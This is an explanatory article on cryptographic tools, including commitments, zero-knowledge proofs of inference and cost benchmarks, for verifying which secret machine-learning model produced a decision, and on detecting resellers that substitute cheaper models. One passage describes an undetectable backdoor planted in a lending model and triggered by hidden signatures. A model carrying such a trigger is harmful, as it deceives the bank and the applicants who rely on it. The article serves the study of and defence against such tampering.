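# Can cryptography constrain machine learning systems run for profit or control?

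## The concern and the cryptographic tools proposed

Companies and public bodies use machine learning systems, or models, to grant loans, price insurance, rank posts and pick out people for investigation. A model learns its decision rule from past data rather than having a programmer write it. The people it judges seldom see the rule, and they usually cannot tell whether the operator, the organisation that runs the system, applies the rule it describes. The operator may gain by misreporting what it does. Cryptographers have been working on methods that would let the operator prove specific facts about a model to outside parties while keeping the model secret. An outside party is anyone else who wants assurance about the system, such as a customer, a regulator or a court.

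In *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, a 2018 lecture to fellow cryptographers, Shafi Goldwasser said that people were already using models to forecast disease trends, markets and traffic. Models also gave their users power over individuals, by helping to decide which neighbourhoods to police, which suspects to deny bail as flight risks, and who would get a loan. Goldwasser, an MIT professor who had won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, called this a "sudden shift of power" that could leave the public "unprotected and unregulated". She argued that cryptography should "play a central role in ensuring power of algorithms is not abused", since the field had spent more than thirty years on keeping computations private and correct even when the people running them are dishonest.

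In the lecture, Goldwasser separated problems that cryptographers were already addressing from those they were not. The first group included privacy, for both the training data and the model. It also included the demand that nobody tamper with models or introduce "bias for profit or control". To meet this demand, she proposed limiting the influence of malicious training data and proving that a model came from the data its maker reported. Fairness and accountability had yet to be addressed, and they lacked definitions that cryptographers could work with.

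Goldwasser returned to the programme in her 2025 Strachey Lecture at the University of Oxford, *Privacy, Verification, Robustness*, and put definitions at its centre. In the university's transcript, she describes cryptography as a way to use untrusted technology as if it could be trusted. Her recipe is to define the task, describe the adversary's powers and limits mathematically, define what would count as a secure solution, then build one and prove that it meets the definition under stated assumptions. Applied to machine learning, the recipe gives a different adversary for each worry. For privacy, it is whoever trains on other people's data. For verification, it is the company that trained the model, which may have cut corners to save resources or done something other than it claims. For robustness, it may simply be nature, because the data a model receives next year will differ from the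 data it was trained on. Goldwasser said it would be "ridiculous not to assume" that a service provider has some bad people working for it.

A proof establishes one exact statement, called its specification, which somebody has to choose. Before anyone can prove that a system is "fair" or "safe", they have to define those words as formulas.

### One refused claim, five questions

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims and keeps the model secret for reasons of privacy and competition. A regulator wants to know that the model is accurate. A customer whose claim the insurer has denied wants to know that the denial came from the model the regulator examined. Because the insurer saves money on every claim it denies, neither the regulator nor the customer has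 much reason to trust what it says.

They could be asking any of five things:

1. Which model is running? The insurer may have shown the regulator one model and installed another.
2. Did that model produce this output? A clerk may have overridden it, or a cheaper model may have handled the claim.
3. Does the model have the property the insurer claims for it, such as 95% accuracy, or similar approval rates for men and women?
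4. How did the insurer train it, and on whose records?
5. Does the check cover every decision? The insurer could attach proofs to the claims that someone is likely to contest, and settle the rest some other way.

Answering one of these does not answer the others. The customer could have a flawless proof that the approved model refused her claim, and the model could still be wrong about her. In the Strachey Lecture, Goldwasser likewise distinguished accuracy on average from correctness in a single case: even if a model is right 99% of the time, you have no assurance that the answer it just gave you is right. She also said that verification must take less data, computing or access than training a model, because otherwise an outside party might as well train its own.

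### Pinning down a secret model

The simplest tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. If the insurer publishes the hash of its model file today, anyone who later obtains a file can hash it and check whether it is the same model file.

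A bare hash still leaks some information, however. Goldwasser's 2018 lecture gives a toy rule that could decide a loan or bail application from three yes-or-no facts. It approves the application if the first and third hold, or if the first and second hold and the third does not. Three such facts can combine in eight ways, and a rule assigns yes or no to each combination, so only 2⁸ = 256 rules exist. A competitor could hash all 256 and see which one matches. There are far too many possible large models to try this way, but an outsider could still test whether the insurer had taken a publicly downloadable one.

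A commitment fixes this weakness by mixing in a random value. Luck and colleagues write it as com = Commit(*m*; ρ), where *m* is the model and ρ is the randomness. One common construction hashes the two together. The operator publishes com and keeps *m* and ρ. To "open" the commitment, the operator reveals both so that others can redo the calculation. The scheme must be hiding, so that com leaks nothing about *m*, and binding, so that the operator cannot feasibly open the same com to a different model. Binding stops the insurer from passing an audit with one model and secretly swapping in another.

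Often a company needs to commit to a long list, such as a million claim records, while an outside party needs to check only one entry. A Merkle tree does this with hashes alone. With four records, the insurer hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, hashes h₁ with h₂ to get h₁₂ and h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and finally hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get a single root, which it publishes. To show a customer that the third record is on the list, the insurer gives her that record, h₄ and h₁₂. She hashes the record to get h₃, hashes h₃ with h₄, hashes the result with h₁₂, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. For a million records, she would need about twenty hashes from the insurer. If the insurer mixed a random value into each record before hashing it, she learns nothing about the other records.

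Digital signatures show who published a message, which the tools above do not. The signer uses a secret key to compute a tag for the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the tag, but only the holder of the secret key can feasibly make a valid one for a new message. A regulator can therefore sign the commitment to a model that has passed its audit, and customers can check that the approval is genuine.

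Digital signatures can also be used to hide a back door in a model. Goldwasser's Strachey Lecture gives the example of a bank that sends its old loan records to an outside firm and gets a lending model back. Someone at the firm who may want a loan later has added a small component to the network that checks whether an application carries a valid signature on its own contents, hidden in slight changes to the figures. If it does, the model approves the loan. Otherwise the model behaves as the bank expects. If secure digital signatures exist, a tester who can only submit applications and read the answers has no feasible way of detecting the back door, and even someone who has seen doctored applications cannot make a new one. For testers who can inspect the model's internal numbers, Goldwasser and her co-authors have shown undetectability only for very restricted models with a single layer. Even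 so, the back door is a serious problem for any regulator who relies only on submitting test cases and checking the results.

### Proving a statement about a secret

The most powerful of the basic tools is the zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it.

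In a standard classroom illustration, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour, one red and one green. The verifier holds the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she has good reason to believe that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

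Luck and colleagues define the three relevant properties for a model. The public statement might be "the model inside this commitment makes few errors on these test cases", and the secret evidence, which cryptographers call the witness, is the model and its random value.

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: a cheating prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability. Audits usually need a stronger form, in which the prover must actually possess the evidence.
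- Zero knowledge: the exchange leaks nothing beyond the fact that such evidence exists.

A proof can also be much easier to check than the original work was to do. Goldwasser's example in the Strachey Lecture is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a model answers 18 for the numbers 252 and 198. To be sure, one could run the whole calculation again. But if the model also supplies the multipliers 4 and −5, a few lines of arithmetic settle it: 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, and 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide that combination, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. (Nothing is secret here. The example is about cheap checking, not about zero knowledge.)

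Goldwasser and two of her students trained a small language model to produce the multipliers along with its answers. An earlier model had reached 99.8% accuracy on this task without giving any proof. Their model at first gave an answer with a valid proof about 60% of the time, and other training methods raised that to 96%. Both figures are below 99.8%, but the proofs let the user know which answers are safe to rely on, which was not possible with the earlier model.

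Nobody can write down such an equation for when the insurer is right to refuse a claim, and Goldwasser left open what "correct" should mean outside areas like mathematics. So for systems like the insurer's, cryptographers mostly prove only that a particular model did the calculation, or that it scored well enough on a particular test.

Most of these guarantees also rest on assumptions. They hold against an adversary with limited computing power, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they look. Other schemes assume that several parties will not collude, or that secrets stored in hardware cannot be extracted. Two findings in 2026 challenged assumptions of the mathematical kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand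 quantum computers. No production system was affected. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out in October how products should move to those standards, including for digital signatures.

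The two companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any proof system for machine learning depends on them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, took the discoveries as a reason for vigilance and argued that confidence in a system should come from its surviving serious attempts to break it. (Goldwasser has a commercial interest, having co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells tools for computing on encrypted data.) That seems right, but it means that an insurer's commitments and signatures can be trusted only for a limited time. A court may want to rely on them ten years after the refusal, and if somebody has broken the signature scheme by then, a forger could backdate an approval.

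### From the audit to the single decision

With these parts the insurer can, in principle, satisfy both the regulator and the customer while keeping its model secret. Luck and colleagues' scheme works roughly as follows.

1. The insurer commits to its model and gives the commitment to an auditor, an outside party that tests the system under an agreed procedure. Here the regulator does the job itself.
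2. The regulator supplies an audit set, the inputs on which it will test the model. Say it consists of 1,000 past claims for which the right decision is known.
3. The insurer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gets no more than an agreed share of them wrong. With a threshold of 5%, the regulator learns that there were at most 50 mistakes. It does not learn how many there were, or anything about how the model works.
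4. The regulator signs the commitment, and the insurer publishes it.
5. When the insurer refuses a claim, it sends the customer the decision with a proof of inference. This is a proof that a committed model, given a stated input, produced a stated output. The customer checks that the input is her own claim, that the proof is valid and that the commitment is the one the regulator signed.

The audit in step 3 checks the claimed property, and the proof in step 5 establishes which model ran and that it produced this refusal. The commitment shows that the model that passed the audit is the one that refused the customer. To cover training as well, the insurer would have to commit to its training data and prove that the agreed procedure, run on that data, yields this model. Cryptography does not settle coverage here. Every customer has to receive a proof and check it, or have someone check it for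 her, and a decision without a proof has to count as invalid.

The order of the first two steps matters. In many published schemes, the operator sees the audit set before it commits to a model. Luck and colleagues point out that soundness applies only to the exact statement proved, which covers one fixed set of test cases. An insurer that knew the 1,000 claims in advance could build a model that handles those claims perfectly and rejects nearly all others, and its proof would still be valid.

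### Why publishing the code is not enough

An obvious, simpler alternative to these tools is to make operators publish their source code or decision policy. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) examined that proposal in detail in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers. They think disclosure often helps, but cannot do as much as legal scholars had expected. Machine learning makes the problem worse because a learning system's source code contains the method of learning, while the rule that decides a claim is in the numbers produced by training, so a reader of the code never sees that rule.

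If the insurer published those numbers as well, competitors could copy them, and dishonest claimants could study them to find out what gets a false claim through. Tax authorities have the same problem with the signs they use to select returns for audit. Systems also change, and some update after every decision, so a published version of them is out of date as soon as it appears.

Even if the insurer publishes everything and never changes it, the customer has only the insurer's word that it applied the published rule to her. Kroll and colleagues give the example of someone whom an airport guard has pulled aside for a search, and who wonders whether the rule really selected them or an official singled them out. Similarly, someone who reads the feed-ranking code that the social network X has published may wonder whether that code fills their own feed.

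This is even harder when the program uses randomness. The United States gives out some visas by lottery, for example. Even if the lottery program and its inputs were public, an official could run it repeatedly until the names they want came up, and every run would follow the published code.

Kroll and colleagues instead want procedural regularity, the assurance that the same announced rules governed every case. It has four conditions. First, the operator used the same policy for each decision. Second, it fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whom the policy would affect. Third, anyone with the policy and the inputs could reproduce each decision. Fourth, no interested party controlled any random choice involved. A commitment with a reliable date satisfies the second condition, and zero-knowledge proofs can establish the first and third for people who are not allowed to see the policy.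 The fourth needs a source of randomness that the operator can neither choose nor predict. Kroll and colleagues also insist that operators design for this from the start, because the tools available while building a system are far stronger than any that can be added afterwards.

Kroll and colleagues say that a rule can meet all four conditions and still be bad. In a reply to their article, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argued that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes. The Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority's risk model counted foreign nationality against parents, would have been just as unjust if every score had come with a cryptographic proof.

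## Proving that a fixed model produced a given output

In the scheme of Luck and colleagues, when the insurer refuses a customer, it also sends her a proof of inference. The proof must cover every step of the model's calculation, which for a large language model can mean more than a hundred trillion multiplications. Yet the customer must be able to check it on an ordinary computer without seeing the model. To make this possible, cryptographers rewrite the calculation as equations between whole numbers, then test huge batches of those equations at random points, where a false equation almost never holds.

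Most of this work concerns neural networks, which calculate in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a large table (a matrix) of learned numbers called weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. One common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have more complicated steps, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one.

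### Turning the model into equations

The operator first commits to the weights. A plain hash of the model file would bind the operator to those weights, but the operator could use the hash only by revealing the file. Proof systems instead use a polynomial commitment, which treats the weights as values of a polynomial. The operator can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses, without revealing the weights.

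The next problem is rounding, because an exact proof needs a calculation with only one right answer. Models normally calculate in floating point, where the processor rounds after each step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, which presents a proof system for language models, that the results can change with the software and with the number of requests the machine handles together. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it, so a single changed token can change all the later ones.

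The operator converts the model to fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 100, 0.73 becomes 73 and 2.25 becomes 225. Their product is 16,425, and dividing by 100 and rounding down gives 164, which stands for 1.64. The operator supplies the quotient and remainder, and proves that 16,425 = 100 × 164 + 25 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Without the limit on the remainder, the operator could claim that the quotient was 150, with a remainder of 1,425.

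All of this arithmetic takes place in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a prime *p* much as hours do at twelve. The random tests need a field because an equation of low degree has few solutions there. But wrapping could also let the operator cheat. If *p* is 101, then 7 × 15 = 105 wraps around to 4, and the operator could pass off 4 as the product. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which allows fast arithmetic on ordinary processors. A single entry in a language model's matrix product can reach about half a billion, close enough to the prime that Solberg had to prove limits on every quantity in the model to rule out wrapping. Some earlier systems used primes of roughly 250 bits, which are far larger than any value in the model but make each multiplication slower.

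Every remaining operation becomes one or more equations, called constraints. To prove that *c* is the larger of *a* and *b*, for instance, the operator shows that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, so that *c* equals one of the two, and that neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. A finite field doesn't distinguish negative numbers from positive ones (with *p* = 101, −5 is the same as 96), so the operator proves the second condition by showing that both differences lie in an agreed range of small numbers.

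*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that writes these millions of constraints automatically. It takes a model written for TensorFlow, a standard machine learning library, and lays out its calculation as a grid of cells with constraints on them. There are many ways to lay out the same model, and some take much longer to prove than others. The number of rows has to be a power of two, so one row too many can nearly double the proving time. Restricting the compiler to one fixed way of expressing each operation made proving up to 24 times slower.

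### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Matrix products make up most of a network's arithmetic, so a cheap way to check them is worth a lot. Rusins Freivalds published one in 1977. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The operator claims that their product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random list *r*, say (1, 2), and multiplies everything by that:

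- B*r* = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- A(B*r*) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- C*r* = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The last two lines match, so the claim passes. If the operator had changed the 22 to 23, the first entry of C*r* would have been 65, and the test would have failed.

A cheat who knows *r* in advance can pass this check with a false product. With *r* = (1, 2), a false first row of C such as (21, 21) gives 21 + 2 × 21 = 63, the same as the true row, because its two errors cancel. With *r* = (1, 3), the false row gives 84 and the true one 85. Chen and colleagues point out that the operator must therefore commit to the matrices and the claimed product before anyone draws *r*.

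If the verifier draws each entry of *r* uniformly from a field of size *p*, a false product passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for Solberg's prime. To see why, let D be the difference between C and the true product. If C is wrong, D has some non-zero entry *d*, say in column *j*. The test passes only if D*r* is zero in every row, and in the row containing *d* this means that *d* × *rⱼ* plus some other terms equals zero. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, exactly one of the *p* possible values of *rⱼ* makes that true. If the entries could only be 0 or 1, the bound would be 1/2, and *k* independent tests would reduce it to 1/2ᵏ.

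Freivalds' test avoids more work as the matrices grow. Multiplying two 5,120-by-5,120 matrices in the usual way takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the test needs 79 million, about 1,700 times fewer. In the ZKML compiler, the operator can compute the product outside the proof and include only the test in it.

This check still requires reading all three matrices, and the customer is not allowed to see the weights. Many systems therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value.

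In the same example, rows 0 and 1 of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4). Continuing them in a straight line makes row 2 equal to (5, 6), although A has no such row. Columns 0 and 1 of B are (5, 7) and (6, 8), so continuing them in the same way makes column 3 equal to (8, 10). If C is AB, then the entry of the extended C in row 2 and column 3 must be 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. Extending the numbers in C does give 100. Suppose the verifier has picked this row and column at random. The operator now has to prove that the sum is 100.

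1. The operator draws a line through each pair of factors. The line through 5 and 6 is 5 + X, and the line through 8 and 10 is 8 + 2X. It sends their product, g(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random value for X, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The operator must now show that the two lines have values at X = 4 that multiply to 144. They are 9 and 16.

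The 9 is a value of the extended weight matrix, and the operator can prove it from its polynomial commitment. The 16 is a value of the extended input to this layer. That input is the previous layer's output, so the operator proves the 16 with another sumcheck, and repeats this layer by layer back to the original input, which the customer knows.

If the true sum is 100 and the operator claims 101, it has to send a quadratic that differs from the correct one. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so checking at a random X almost always detects the false claim. For a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the protocol takes *n* rounds, and a false claim goes undetected with probability at most *nd* divided by the size of the field, where *d* is the degree of the polynomials (two here). A sum of 5,120 terms, padded with zeros to 8,192, takes 13 rounds. Solberg draws the random values from a larger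 field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which makes the probability negligible.

In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum presented a protocol that uses sumcheck to verify a layered calculation, working backwards from its output. Solberg's prover and several others still rely on the protocol.

### Looking up the non-linear functions

Sumcheck works well for multiplication and addition, but ReLU and softmax need other operations. One option is to break a number into bits and write equations for the bits. For ReLU on a 16-bit number, this takes 18 cells in the grid of Chen and colleagues. Another is a lookup table listing every possible input next to its correct output. The table has 65,536 rows, but each use takes only two cells, so it saves cells overall when the model applies the function many times. Functions such as the exponential in softmax are hard to express efficiently any other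 way.

The operator then has to prove that every pair it used is somewhere in the table. A method that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, called LogUp, does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the model looked up 1, 3 and 3. The operator declares how often it used each entry: once, never and twice. The verifier picks a random Z and checks that

1/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) = 1/(Z − 1) + 0/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 3).

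If the operator had used a 5, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no set of counts on the right could make the two sides equal except at a few values of Z. For a table with inputs and outputs, the verifier first uses a random multiplier to combine each pair into one number.

On its own, this check would miss a false value that an operator looked up *p* times, because adding *p* copies of anything in a field of size *p* gives zero. Solberg's proof for a text of 16,384 tokens involves 720 billion lookups, hundreds of times *p*, so the prover splits them into 726 batches, each with fewer than *p* lookups, and proves each batch's total separately.

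### What the customer receives

All these tests assume a verifier who sends the operator random numbers and receives replies. An insurer cannot do this with everyone who might later want to check a decision. In the usual solution, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found in 1986, the operator calculates each random number itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. It cannot choose a convenient number, because any change to an earlier message gives an unrelated hash. The proof is then a file that anyone can check at any time.

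The customer checks this file against the input, the output and the published commitment. A good specification for a language model needs more detail. Solberg's covers the prompt, every token of the answer, the rule for choosing among likely tokens, and a random number from the customer that fixes any randomness in the choice. It also covers when the answer should stop, because otherwise a provider could save money by cutting replies short and the shortened replies would still count as valid. The customer must also see any hidden instructions that the provider put in front of the prompt, because the proof applies only to the exact prompt the model received. A provider could still refuse to answer until the customer's random number happened to produce a reply it liked, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

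The techniques so far make a proof convincing but do not keep the weights secret. Some of the operator's commitments and messages depend on the weights, so a zero-knowledge proof adds random masks to them. Solberg's proofs do not have these masks yet, so each one reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and somebody who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out the whole model. These proofs suit an auditor checking a model that anyone can download, but the insurer would gradually reveal its model by using them.

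### What a proof costs

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how long it took to prove and check outputs from eight models. Proving an output took 2.45 seconds for a network that recognises handwritten digits. It took about an hour for a cut-down version of the language model GPT-2, with 81 million parameters (learned numbers), on a machine with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory. Checking the GPT-2 proof took 18.7 seconds, and checking any of the others took less than a tenth of a second.

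In the same year, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which generates proofs on a graphics processor (GPU) and handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues wrote in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that general-purpose proofs typically take at least a thousand times as much computation as the original calculation, and concluded that full proofs for large models still looked infeasible.

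By November 2026 that conclusion needed revising. Solberg proved a complete run of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on a single GPU in a minute and a half. Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters for each token. The table shows one complete proof from each system. Its figures for zkLLM and FlashProve come from Solberg.

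| System | Model | Text covered | Hardware | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | Distilled GPT-2, 81 million parameters | One fixed-length input | 128 virtual CPUs | 61 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 13 minutes | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds | No |
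| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | 223 seconds for all 24 | Yes |

Solberg's proofs are 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's per parameter and token. Part of the speedup comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and part from leaving out zero knowledge, which would hide the weights. FlashProve hides the weights and is about as fast as Solberg's system per token and parameter in use. But by default, each of its proofs checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Neither setting catches a reply that stops too soon.

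For an operator, the relevant comparison is between proving an output and running the model without a proof. Solberg's own software runs the 4,096-token example in 1.86 seconds, so the proof takes 50 times as long. Compared with a faster conventional set-up on the same GPU, it takes about 90 times as long. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a conventional system needs just to read the text in. At rental prices, one of Solberg's proofs costs 6.4 cents, which is a lot for a chat reply but very little for a decision about a mortgage or surgery. A company that wanted to prove a million such answers a day would pay $64,000 a day and keep more than a thousand GPUs busy.

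Proofs also have to be sent to the verifier. Solberg's are 106 to 477 mebibytes, depending on the model and the length of the text, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve's are about 19 megabytes. Solberg plans to replace each proof with a smaller one showing that the verifier would have accepted the original, but only some of the parts for this exist so far.

Some headline timings cover only part of a model. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a transformer's computation one layer at a time. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the output commitment must match the next layer's input commitment. Otherwise, an operator could combine valid layer proofs from different runs. Separate machines can prove the layers in parallel, and a doubtful layer can be rechecked alone.

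Wang reports that proving one part of a layer takes 6.3 seconds whatever the layer's width, because the proof reserves the same amount of space each time and small models leave most of it empty. The other part, attention, is slower. On a single CPU, a whole layer took 94 seconds at a width of 128, the largest Wang measured. GPT-2 has a width of 768. For that size Wang estimates 68 seconds a layer, assuming a GPU that speeds up the main operation 15 to 30 times. All twelve layers in turn would then take about 14 minutes. NanoZK has therefore not yet proved GPT-2, and its timings are not directly comparable with zkLLM's. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds for models of just over a billion parameters, but those timings also cover only some of the operations.

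### Proving one model and serving another

Converting a model to integers also changes it slightly. Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of three small image classifiers changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. The loss is larger for large language models. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a standard 8-bit compressed version. Its score falls from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg traced about a third of the loss in prediction quality to rounding inside the attention step. Finer rounding there would lengthen the proof by an estimated 30 to 68%.

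Providers serve floating-point models, but the proofs cover integer versions of them. Song considers this mismatch a more basic flaw than the overhead of proving. When the two versions produce different tokens, an honest provider cannot prove the output it actually gave. That failure can also leak information about the secret computation, because whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model.

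The objection is valid against a provider that serves one model and proves the outputs of another. Solberg avoids this mismatch by serving the integer model itself. Solberg's software generates text about as fast as the compressed version when handling one request at a time, but at 79% of its speed when handling 32 at once, and it is much slower at processing long prompts. The customer gets a slightly worse model, but also an exact proof that this model produced her output.

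Song would instead leave the floating-point model unchanged and check random pieces of its calculation, allowing for rounding. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses sampling, and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. These methods prove less; under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass.

### X's ranking code

Twitter's 2023 code release shows what a proof of inference could add to published code. At the end of March that year, the company, now called X, released much of the code that chooses posts for people's feeds, but kept back the trained weights and the data behind them. Chen and colleagues cite a report on the technology news site Engadget headlined "What did Twitter's 'open source' algorithm actually reveal? Not a lot". Readers could learn what kind of network ranked the posts, but they could not rerun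 a ranking, and they had to take Twitter's word that the published code was the code it ran.

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, which built the ZKML compiler, used that network, a 48-million-parameter model of a type called MaskNet, as one of its test cases. Proving one evaluation took 358.7 seconds on a machine with 32 virtual processors. The proof was under 7 kilobytes, and checking it took 22 milliseconds. This was a laboratory test, and Twitter did not attach proofs to users' feeds. Proving the ranking of a hundred candidate posts for one user would have taken the machine ten hours, which is too slow for a live feed. An insurer with a model of the same size could prove its outputs for 10,000 claims a day with about 42 such machines.

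If Twitter had published a commitment to its weights and supplied proofs on request, a user could have confirmed that the committed model gave a particular post a particular score, and that everyone got the same model. If staff had swapped in another model for some users, the proofs for those users would have failed. Twitter could have kept the weights secret, but this compiler would have required it to reveal the network's structure, which it had already done.

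The proof would have left much unverified. The model's inputs include what the company has recorded about the user and the post, and a proof of inference does not show that those records are accurate. Chen and colleagues say that an audit would need other tools to check them, such as a database whose answers the company can prove correct. The proof would also have covered only the ranking model. Other code decides which posts to rank, and may filter or reorder them afterwards. If an engineer multiplied one author's scores by ten after the model had run, every proof would still be valid. Even a valid proof would not have shown whether the model favoured angry posts or buried posts from one political side.

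In January 2026 X published code for a successor, in which a transformer based on the Grok language model predicts how a user will react to each post. Researchers complained that they still could not audit a real feed because the company had left out the training data and the numbers that determine how much each predicted reaction counts. X could have addressed part of this complaint with a zero-knowledge proof, by committing to the missing numbers and proving, without revealing them, that it used the same ones for everybody. Researchers still would not have learned whether a reply counts for more than a like.

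### What the proofs rest on

If the compiler translates a model into equations incorrectly, the proof will be about the wrong calculation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and did not formally verify their compiler. In one test, Solberg built a false calculation that relied on a number wrapping around the prime. The verifier rejected it, but accepted it when a single range check was removed from the software. The protocol behind FlashProve has a computer-checked proof of soundness, but Anthropic has only tested the programs that implement it.

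The customer also needs to get the commitment, the lookup tables and the other fixed numbers from somewhere other than the operator. An operator that supplied its own tables could replace ReLU with any function it chose, and its proofs would still verify. Anyone can recalculate these values for a public model, but for the insurer's secret model the customer has to rely on the regulator's signature.

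The systems rely on different mathematical assumptions. Wang's proofs, zkLLM's and those of Chen and colleagues use elliptic curves and depend on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find how many times someone has added a point on the curve to itself. One of the two versions of ZKML also needs a set of public numbers generated from a secret that must then be destroyed. More than 75 people helped generate the numbers that Chen and colleagues used, and the result is safe as long as at least one of them was honest. Solberg's system and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead of elliptic curves and don't need this setup. Solberg puts the chance that a cheat succeeds on any one attempt at 2⁻¹⁰³, a figure that includes credit for a puzzle that takes about a billion hash calculations per attempt.

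Someone with a large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and then forge proofs in the elliptic-curve systems. Wang says that NanoZK is not secure against such an attack. Nobody knows a comparable attack on hash functions, so the newer systems, which rely on them, are less vulnerable.

It is harder to tell whether the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect these proof systems. A flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography could undermine the older group. A flaw in a common hash function could be worse, since even the elliptic-curve systems usually use hashing to generate their random challenges. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, one of which is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. This is mildly reassuring, but other hash functions, including those in Solberg's system and FlashProve,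 could still be affected.

An operator can prepare for a break in the cryptography by keeping its weights and the inputs to its past decisions. It could then prove those decisions again under a new system, provided that it commits to the same weights in the new system while people can still trust the old commitment.

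## Cheaper checks on which model a service is running

A company that sells access to a language model can save money by answering with a cheaper one. It might use a smaller model, an older release or a quantized copy, which needs less hardware because it stores each weight in fewer bits (4 instead of 16, say). The customer names a model in the request, but a single reply rarely shows which model wrote it. A proof of inference would show whether the named model did, but making one takes at least 50 times as long as running the model. Researchers have therefore developed checks that need much less computation but provide weaker evidence.

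### Evidence of substitution

Much of the evidence concerns unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three popular ones. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also checked 24 endpoints, each a single model sold by one reseller, by comparing their answers to selected questions with those of known models. Eleven failed, and three more gave answers suspiciously far from the official model's.

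A low score could come from an unstable service as well as from a different model. Zhang and colleagues say that even a match with another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. They do not extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test.

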